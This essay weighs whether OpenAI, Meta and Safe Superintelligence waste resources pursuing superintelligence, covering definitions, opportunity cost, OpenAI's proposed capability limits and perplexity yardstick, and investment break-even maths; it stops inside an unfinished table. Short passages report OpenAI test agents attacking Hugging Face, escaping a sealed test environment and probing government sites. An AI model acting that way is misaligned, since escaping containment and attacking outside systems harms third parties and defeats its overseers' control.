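# Do AI firms waste resources by pursuing superintelligence instead of narrower systems?

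## What superintelligence means, and what counts as wasting resources on it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet. Several firms that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Meta, say they want to build it, and they are spending very large sums on chips, data centres and researchers. Critics call that spending wasteful for different reasons. Some think the goal is out of reach. Others think pursuing it uses too much money and electricity, or that AI designed for particular jobs would do people more good.

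### Breadth and level of ability

A narrow system is AI built for one task or a small family of tasks. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays better than any human but can do nothing except chess. A general-purpose model is a single model that people can use for many unrelated tasks. The models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, for example, can each draft a letter, find a bug in a computer program or explain a tax form. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual or economically valuable work, and superintelligence is AI more capable than AGI.

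Ranking these four on a single scale, with chess programs at the bottom, confuses how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separate the two in a grid in *Position* (2023). "Performance" is how a system compares with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with fluent writers of English. "Generality" is the range of tasks over which the system reaches a given performance. The examples below are theirs, and they call the placements approximate.

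| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None |
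| Superhuman: better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold (protein structures) | None; this cell is superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues made these placements in September 2023 and still listed no system in the lower right of the grid when they revised the paper in September 2025. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the top right cell can't be used to judge current models.

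Stockfish sits in the bottom row on the left, and making it stronger would not make it more general. ChatGPT in 2023 had wide range but modest skill. A general system's rating depends on the level it reaches over most tasks, so a model can be superhuman at several things long before it qualifies as a superintelligence. A firm could also aim for the bottom row on the left. This is usually called domain-specific superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best people in one field, such as diagnosis, without being meant to do so in every field.

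The grid's two columns, "narrow" and "general", are too few for some purposes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five levels, the highest being the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A model for all of medicine would fall somewhere between a program that reads mammograms and a chatbot. A recommendation to build "narrower" AI could therefore refer to systems of very different breadth.

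### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The idea of superintelligence is older than any of these systems. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By this he meant a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person in "all the intellectual activities", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, a process now called recursive self-improvement. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

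Good (1962) guessed, without data, that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than one with that of a small lizard, and that spending a small percentage more would then reach the level of "the baby Newton and better". If most of the cost comes before human level and most of the gain after it, stopping halfway is a poor way to save money. But it may be sensible if each further step costs as much as all the earlier ones together.

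Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field", from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. This excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects, and which do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) defines the term as general intelligence far above that of the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". Bostrom's 2014 book, which made the term popular, describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted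 in TIME.

A chess program isn't a superintelligence under any of these definitions, but they differ on borderline cases. Good's machine must outperform people at everything, while Bostrom's may fall short in one or two areas. Bostrom requires a large margin over people, while Morris and colleagues require only that the system outperform everyone. A system slightly better than the best human expert in each field would therefore be a superintelligence on the DeepMind grid but a doubtful case for Bostrom. None of these definitions includes a test for whether a firm has built a superintelligence.

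### Whether AGI already exists

Superintelligence does not exist under any of these definitions. Whether AGI exists is less clear, because people use the term for different things. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models already were AGIs, because generality is what counts and the models could discuss and attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that does mathematics unreliably is not yet general in the sense that matters.

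Stricter definitions compare a system with people, ability by ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a well-educated adult as the standard, divided human cognition into ten abilities weighted at 10% each, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that if a definition requires a system to match people in every ability, one deep gap rules the system out, however well it does on the rest. The 57% score is for a 2025 model and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

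In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of this group that a system outperforms on each of ten faculties. They judged existing tests too patchy to do this reliably, with large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition. People also disagree about whether "general" intelligence is a coherent idea. To assess waste, we only need to know that AGI exists under the loosest definitions and that a claim to have built it under the strict ones needs evidence across every ability.

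### Training, inference and research compute

AI firms spend much of their money on computing. In training, computers run a model on enormous numbers of examples or tasks, score its output, and adjust its internal numbers a little each time so that the next output scores better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests or do work. A firm pays for a training run once, while the cost of inference grows with use. Research compute is the computing used for experiments and for training new models, including many trial runs that never lead to a product. Inference for a paying customer is useful today, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence, while research compute is mostly a bet on later models. The two kinds of spending are hard to separate in a firm's accounts, because a model that researchers train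 as a step towards superintelligence may be the one that customers use next month.

### When spending is waste

In economics, the opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion pursuing superintelligence when its best alternative was to build hospital software worth $12 billion. The opportunity cost is $12 billion. If the superintelligence project returned $11 billion, it would show an accounting profit but still be a worse use of the money than the software.

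The alternatives depend on who is choosing. A firm compares one product with another, an investor compares firms, and a government can compare AI with roads or vaccines. A firm's accounts omit gains and losses to outsiders, so a project can be a bad investment for the firm's shareholders but a good use of society's resources, or the reverse.

Whether a bet is wasteful depends on what the firm knew, or could have known, when it committed the money, not on how the bet turned out. Suppose the same $10 billion buys a one-in-five chance of something worth $100 billion, and otherwise nothing. The bet will probably fail, but its expected value, the average result over many such bets, is $20 billion. That makes it better than the hospital software for anyone who can bear the risk. If the chance is only one in twenty, the expected value drops to $5 billion, and the bet is wasteful even if it succeeds.

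Nobody can look up the chance of success for something that has never been done, and results can take years. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, observed in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) that massive investments in self-driving vehicles had yet to pay off. Three years later the computer scientist Cal Newport, a critic of the superintelligence firms, counted cars that drive themselves through crowded city streets among the most impressive AI systems. Anyone who had judged the technology a failure in 2023 would have done so too early, whether or not investors have since recovered their money.

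### Four claims of waste

People who say that the pursuit of superintelligence wastes resources may be making any of these claims:

1. Present methods cannot reach the goal.
2. The goal is reachable but not worth its cost.
3. Narrower systems would give most of the benefit for less.
4. The resources would do more good outside AI.

Critics often claim both that AI firms can't build superintelligence and that they should spend their resources on something else. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have no idea how to make superintelligent machines, and that they should concentrate on useful products. Newport adds that systems which play games, predict protein structures or drive cars have very little to do with the large language models these firms train. Newport's chief complaint is about harm,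 but the argument about products could hold even if Newport is wrong about what the firms can build. Anyone who objects that superintelligence is too expensive accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that money could buy it.

The useful evidence on whether present methods can reach superintelligence is how abilities and remaining weaknesses change as developers add computing and data. In 2023 O'Shaughnessy doubted that progress could last, because good training text might run out, computing was getting more expensive, and models still made up basic facts. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counters such doubts with later results. The length of software task that models complete half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved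 the Riemann hypothesis. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments challenge the speed and scale of progress, not its direction. Past forecasts are weaker evidence, and they have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Good's machine did not arrive when he predicted, but in 2022 a panel of forecasters with strong records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one in July 2025.

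The word "present" obscures a further disagreement about whether AI will help invent any missing methods. AI firms expect their models to do so, while Newport calls this a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are more direct evidence on this question than the age of the idea.

To show that superintelligence is not worth pursuing, one has to estimate the chance of success, the value of success, and everything spent on the attempt, including electricity, along with any damage to third parties. Newport's example of such damage is the summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The benefits include any useful models developed along the way, even if no firm reaches superintelligence. Revenue is only partial evidence of the benefits, because it shows what customers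 will pay for current products, not what a superintelligence would be worth.

The case for narrower systems is the easiest to test, because both sorts of system exist. A fair test gives them the same task and compares accuracy and total cost, including the cost of building a separate system for every task that one general model would cover. It also has to account for narrow systems that could not have existed without a general one, for instance because their makers trained them to imitate a larger model. Advocates disagree about what should replace superintelligence as the goal, so evidence for one proposal may not support another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for superhuman performance through specialisation, on the grounds that a finite supply of energy goes further when a system uses it on fewer tasks.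 *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes "tool AI", which combines narrow systems with general-purpose models that people can reliably control.

A critic who claims that the resources would do more good outside AI needs figures for what the same money, power or talent would achieve in, say, public health, and some reason to think they would go there. A government can redirect its own budget, but it is harder to predict where private capital would go. An investor who sells shares in an AI firm may well buy shares in a soft-drinks company rather than fund vaccines. O'Shaughnessy has a related worry about governments, which is that superintelligence draws their limited attention and political capital away from AI's more immediate problems.

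## OpenAI and Meta: firms that name superintelligence as their goal

Estimating what a firm spends on superintelligence is easier if we know what the firm means by the word and whether it would build anything different without that goal. OpenAI first described its goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and gradually began to use the word superintelligence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted the word in the summer of 2025, when it also set up a new laboratory and quickly made many expensive hires.

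### OpenAI's move from AGI to superintelligence

In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". A system could meet this standard and still be bad at everything nobody pays for and unable to do some jobs at all. TIME reported in January 2025 that OpenAI also had a financial definition, in an unpublished agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer. Under that agreement, AGI would count as achieved once a system could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, then $100 billion, at which point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models. Neither definition requires AI that is better than the best people, and a very large number of cheap, merely competent systems might satisfy both.

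That same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post called "Reflections" that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. He said the firm was starting to aim past AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define the term, but he wrote that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people can manage alone. He also wrote, "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future."

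TIME read the post as a possible change of position, because OpenAI had earlier stressed that its mission was AGI and not superintelligence. The change was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had already described the first AGI in 2023 as one point on a continuum of intelligence. OpenAI's earlier post *Governance of superintelligence* also gave the prospect of a much better world as one of two reasons for building the technology. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* still gave the company's official mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

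That mission doesn't oblige OpenAI to build anything in particular. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the real mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further.

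### The November 2026 statement

Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They hold that AI should give people more power over their own lives and leave them in charge, which they see as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They want limits even on systems that have exactly the aims their makers intended, because something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026).

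They propose two principles:

1. Developers should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.
2. Before a developer passes each successive threshold of capability, it should have to show that it has adequate safeguards.

They suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If developers agreed to stop at the level where human monitors begin to lose track of a model's actions, a firm whose best model was close to that level would have to improve its monitoring, and demonstrate the improvement, before it trained a stronger one.

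### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limits of this kind need a scale. OpenAI backs perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model learns in pretraining, the first main stage of its training, by predicting text. At each point in a document it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To score the model, testers give it text that it has not seen before and look up the probability it gave to each token that really came next. They then average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign:

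log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, so it would be as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

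OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists later figures from Pachocki's post: about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%, and the range from 0.70 to 0.68 corresponds to about 50%.

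In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that AI only seems to come from many techniques aimed at separate skills, and that most of those techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one much simpler process: training a predictor on a very large body of text. If he is right, perplexity can measure intelligence because it tracks the common source of a model's abilities. The argument also explains why OpenAI doesn't build a separate system for each job.

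OpenAI's own scores show the main weakness of the measure. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an otherwise favourable post, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, above all from teaching models to reason step by step before they answer. A limit set in 2023 at slightly better than GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

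Comparing firms would be even harder because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data, both of which affect the score. Rivals also cannot test their models on OpenAI's private code. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has since disputed the measure on other grounds.

Even a perfect version would not measure AI's ability *relative to people*, which the first principle concerns, because a perplexity score includes no comparison with people. Someone would have to find out by other means what a model can do at each score, and so far developers have learned this only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

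The statement also doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check that firms comply, or set a penalty for those that don't, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Downes, in a 2026 commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, considers it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the second principle would stop a firm without safeguards if anybody enforced it. But nobody does yet, and Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's goal therefore has no fixed end point, which makes its cost very hard to estimate.

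### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff on June 30, 2025, which Fortune published in full. The new organisation's aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". It combined Meta's AI researchers, its AI product teams and the builders of its Llama models with a new laboratory that would develop the next generation of models. Zuckerberg appointed Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, and Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub, to lead the organisation.

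Mark Zuckerberg explained the phrase a month later in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He predicted that everyone would have a superintelligence to help them reach their goals, make things, have adventures and be better friends. He also expected people to spend less time in office software, and their main computers to be devices such as glasses that can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears.

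The letter doesn't define superintelligence, but Zuckerberg defined it for investors the same day. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* quotes his definition as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", and adds that he thought it was probably years away rather than quarters. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition, which allows for a few exceptions. Yet hardly anything in the letter requires such a system. An assistant that remembers a user's friends, sees what the user sees and suggests a good birthday present needs memory and access to private data more than exceptional intelligence. The word "personal" describes who will have the AI and what they will use it for, not how capable it is.

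Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with unnamed others who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". OpenAI's definition of AGI partly fits this description, since it is about outperforming people at paid work. But OpenAI rejects the plan Zuckerberg describes. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything was not the future they wanted, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. OpenAI now lists a "personal AGI" for every individual among its three priorities.

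By late 2026, the two firms were promising users much the same thing, but they still differ in what they expect the most capable AI to do first. OpenAI expects it to do research, including research on AI, while Zuckerberg focuses on private life in his letter. The term has also spread to Microsoft, which has a team for what it calls "humanist superintelligence", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks as Microsoft Unveils ‘Humanist AI’*.

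Meta already had a much simpler assistant than the one the letter describes. In the memo that Fortune published, Zuckerberg wrote that more than a billion people a month were using Meta AI, which ran on the Llama models. The figure is Meta's own, but it is evidence of demand for an assistant, and that demand is valuable whether or not Meta ever builds a superintelligence.

### Whether the goal changes what the firms build

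One way to judge whether OpenAI and Meta waste resources by pursuing superintelligence is to compare their choices with those a firm would make if it only wanted to sell good general-purpose models.

For OpenAI the best evidence is an essay by Pachocki, *An Alien Mind* (2026). The first of the three priorities he lists is to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on keeping AI under human control. The priority has a price. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at research mathematics if it concentrated on that, and it has chosen not to, because he considers self-improving AI and automated safety research more urgent. A firm that was choosing projects for their value to mathematicians would have decided differently. (The breakthroughs in mathematics came anyway, which is some evidence that general training pays off in fields that a developer hasn't singled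 out.)

OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A firm with no interest in superintelligence, but afraid of being overtaken, might do the same. He also says that greatly speeding up AI research may well be the wrong thing for researchers to do collectively. The basic strategy also predates "Reflections". Around 2017 OpenAI's researchers concluded that progress came mainly from more computing power, and the firm sought far more of it than it had planned to use. It also narrowed its research to a few methods that kept improving with scale. This strategy was in place years before Altman announced the new aim, so not all of OpenAI's spending since January 2025 can be attributed to that announcement.

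Meta's goal changed whom it hired. Zuckerberg's memo names 11 new researchers who had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, the voice and image features of its GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini models, including one who had worked at Anthropic on running models for users. Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI in the deal that brought in Wang. Altman said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, though he was not a neutral source, since Meta was recruiting his staff.

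Meta's spending fits an attempt to catch up with its rivals as well as it fits the pursuit of superintelligence, though it is too large to be for a slogan alone. Fortune reported that Llama 4, Meta's latest family of models, had fallen short of expectations, that Meta had repeatedly delayed the largest version, and that it had no reasoning model when its rivals did. Zuckerberg wanted the new laboratory to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". A company that only wanted to catch up would have needed to hire the same people just as quickly.

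Meanwhile, Meta was earning money from narrower uses of AI that don't depend on superintelligence. On the July 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook that quarter and a 6% increase on Instagram. He also said AI was making Meta's advertising more efficient.

The goal of superintelligence seems to have changed Meta's organisation and payroll more than the kind of system it builds. The claim that Meta is wasting money is therefore mostly an objection to the cost of competing in general-purpose models, and it depends on whether those models are profitable. The objection to OpenAI is more specific, because it concerns the research effort and computing that OpenAI puts into an automated researcher when it could use them for something else.

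### O'Sullivan's argument about money and power

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that the firms' talk of superintelligence is a strategy for power. He observes that the people who warn most loudly about it are the ones building it, and that the warnings make them look like reluctant guardians whom the world can't do without. In his account, this role suits the firms because it requires enormous capital, little regulation and decisions by a few people. Investors may also stop asking when a firm will turn a profit if they think it is making humanity's last invention. Predictions that AGI is five to 20 years away help the firms too, because the date is near enough to justify investing now and too distant for anyone to be held to it.

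O'Sullivan argues that as money goes to the largest models, other approaches lose funding, and researchers who might have worked on AI that people can understand, or on AI for social purposes, join the big laboratories instead. The prediction then seems to come true because it attracted the resources. He describes the bet as lopsided because private firms keep the gains if it succeeds, while the public is left with much of the cost of the data centres if it fails.

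O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman. Within days he was back, and the board members who had tried to limit his power were resigning. O'Sullivan concludes that profit had been the goal all along. But the episode is better evidence about who held power at OpenAI than about what anyone there believed. An employee could have sided with Altman for the money, because they thought he was the best person to lead the work, or both.

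There is decent evidence that the belief is sincere. Altman wrote in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit and well before Microsoft invested billions in it, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Pachocki recalls spending a night at the office in mid-2023, after the first promising results on reasoning models, trying to take in the idea that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. Recollections are easy to offer, so it is stronger evidence that OpenAI published its perplexity scores even though, as Pachocki acknowledges, they give competitors a clearer picture of where the firm stands.

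OpenAI's pause in training is the most dramatic evidence, but it is weaker than it first appears. On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing it. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Altman and Brockman later wrote that pausing had come "at a real competitive cost".

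The pause lasted 11 days, and training started again on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced this only on October 23, when it said it had tightened security and cut off internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Lawmakers were already pressing AI firms to slow down, and any company that sells agents would need to stop them from breaking out, whatever its views on superintelligence. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Two weeks before the pause, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service to protect capacity for existing ones, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Pausing research costs a firm less when it can use the idle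 machines to serve customers. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop for a short time after a serious failure of control, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the firm expects to build a superintelligence.

However, in 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team it had created to find ways to steer superintelligent systems, after both the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. This is evidence against OpenAI's commitment to controlling superintelligence, but a firm can neglect control and still seriously intend to build superintelligence.

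O'Sullivan could accept most of this. People can sincerely believe in something that also makes them rich, and talk of superintelligence can attract capital whatever the speaker privately thinks. But if warnings, calls for limits and pauses all count as ways of looking indispensable, almost nothing a firm does could count against his view of its motives. His account of the money is easier to check, and it fits OpenAI better than Meta. In early 2025 OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so it depended on investors who believed in its future. Meta had revenue of $47.5 billion in a single quarter that year and could pay for a lot of AI from its existing business. Meta is the better example of concentrated power. In his memo, Zuckerberg listed the company's structure among its advantages because it lets Meta act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness" than others.

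O'Sullivan's remaining argument is that the pursuit of superintelligence draws talent and money away from better projects. A firm can do this just as easily whether or not it believes in its goal. His examples of better projects include small, locally run systems for health care and farming in poorer countries, and low-power models that communities host themselves. He doesn't estimate what these projects would achieve with more money, or how much of Meta's or OpenAI's money would ever reach them.

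## Safe Superintelligence: the expected return on a company without a product

OpenAI and Meta would have reasons to build general-purpose models even if neither wanted superintelligence, so it is hard to say how much of their spending to attribute to that goal. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), by contrast, sells nothing, and all of its spending is a bet on superintelligence. Investors have put about $8 billion into the company.

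### From the founding to Nvidia's investment

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and longtime chief scientist of OpenAI, helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that in 2012 persuaded many researchers to train large neural networks on graphics chips. He later led the research behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, a venture capitalist who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and says its business model protects the work from short-term commercial pressure.

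When SSI launched, Fortune (2024) found it unclear how investors would earn a return. In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how the company would make money. Sutskever replied that it was concentrating on research and that the answer "will reveal itself".

Although it had no product, SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, an analysis by the forecasting firm FutureSearch. Early that year, Fortune (2025) put the value of Anthropic, which had products and paying customers, at around $60 billion. SSI has roughly 50 employees, so its $32 billion valuation comes to about $640 million per employee.

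Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Sutskever told Patel that Gross had gained "a lot of near-term liquidity" from the move and that nobody had followed him.

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, announced a "substantial" investment in SSI and a long-term partnership (NVIDIA, 2026). Neither company disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026). SSI said the money would let it increase its computing tenfold in 12 months and that its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia said it invested after getting a rare look at SSI's research.

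### The model that did not arrive in August

A month later many people expected SSI's first model within days. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, had said on a podcast that the company planned to release one in August. Then Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, posted that he had just received access to the most important model release of the year. He didn't name the model, but readers guessed it was SSI's, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

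The rumours were about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Developers normally fix a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, before release. A user can give the model a new document, but the model loses the text when the conversation ends. SSI's model was supposed to update its weights as it read. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) attributed this claim to unnamed experts and added that such a model might reduce both the advantage of size and the number of chips AI firms need. Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

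As of November 25, 2026, SSI had not released a model or published a paper. FutureSearch now gives a 3% chance that the company will release or announce anything before the end of the year, down from 38% in August, and a 40% chance that it will show the public nothing through 2028. One of its reasons for not going lower is an interview, which it dates to July 2026, in which Sutskever seemed more open to early releases. That interview was his conversation with Patel eight months earlier, so it isn't a sign of a recent change of plan.

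SSI never announced a date, so missing a rumoured one is weak evidence about its research. But the company says so little that outsiders have very little else to judge by.

### Sutskever's case for a small laboratory

Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as a period when AI researchers looked for new ideas, and 2020 to 2025 as one when they mostly made existing methods bigger. He told Patel that the current approach would go some distance "and then peter out", because models generalise much worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anybody designing a scoring system for each manoeuvre. Evolution may explain some of this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement. But it can't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, so Sutskever infers that human brains use some better general principle of learning, which he thinks machines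 could use too.

Sutskever has an unusual idea of superintelligence. He agreed when Patel suggested that he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. He compared it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little at first. Under Bostrom's definition, this learner wouldn't count as superintelligent until it surpassed the experts, so SSI could succeed by its own standard some years before it had anything as valuable as people would expect a superintelligence to be.

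Testing a new idea may take little computing power. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He also argued that SSI's $3 billion was closer to its rivals' research budgets than it seemed, because they spend so much of their money on inference, sales staff and product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. Sutskever responded that OpenAI divides its research among many more projects.

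Patel's better point was that researchers adopted the transformer only after it had kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small laboratory can find a promising idea cheaply but still need a lot of money to learn whether it is the right one. SSI's decision to buy ten times more computing fits this pattern, and the company may need more money beyond the $5 billion.

Progress also doesn't appear to have stalled in the past 12 months. OpenAI's perplexity scores, for example, barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have since improved a great deal. This doesn't refute Sutskever, who expected current models to keep improving and doubted only that they would learn as people do. But it means SSI has to overtake stronger competitors than it faced in 2025.

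### The break-even probability

To find out how likely success has to be for a long shot like this to make sense, suppose that an investor buys a stake for C and needs an average return of r a year. After T years the investment must be worth C(1+r)^T on average. If the stake will be worth V on success and nothing on failure, its average value is the chance of success multiplied by V. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

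p = C(1+r)^T / V

An investor who puts in $5 billion for ten years and requires a return of 15% a year needs an expected payoff of 5 × 1.15¹⁰, or about $20.2 billion. If the stake would be worth $500 billion on success, the investment breaks even when the chance of success is 20.2 / 500, or about 4%.

The rate r should be the return the investor could expect from other investments of similar risk. Venture capitalists often aim for a much higher return from each company, because they expect most of them to fail. Using that target as r would count the failures twice.

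Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was "5 to 20" years away. If the stake and the $500 billion stay the same, the break-even probability varies widely over that range.

| Years until success | Break-even chance at 15% a year | Break-even chance at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
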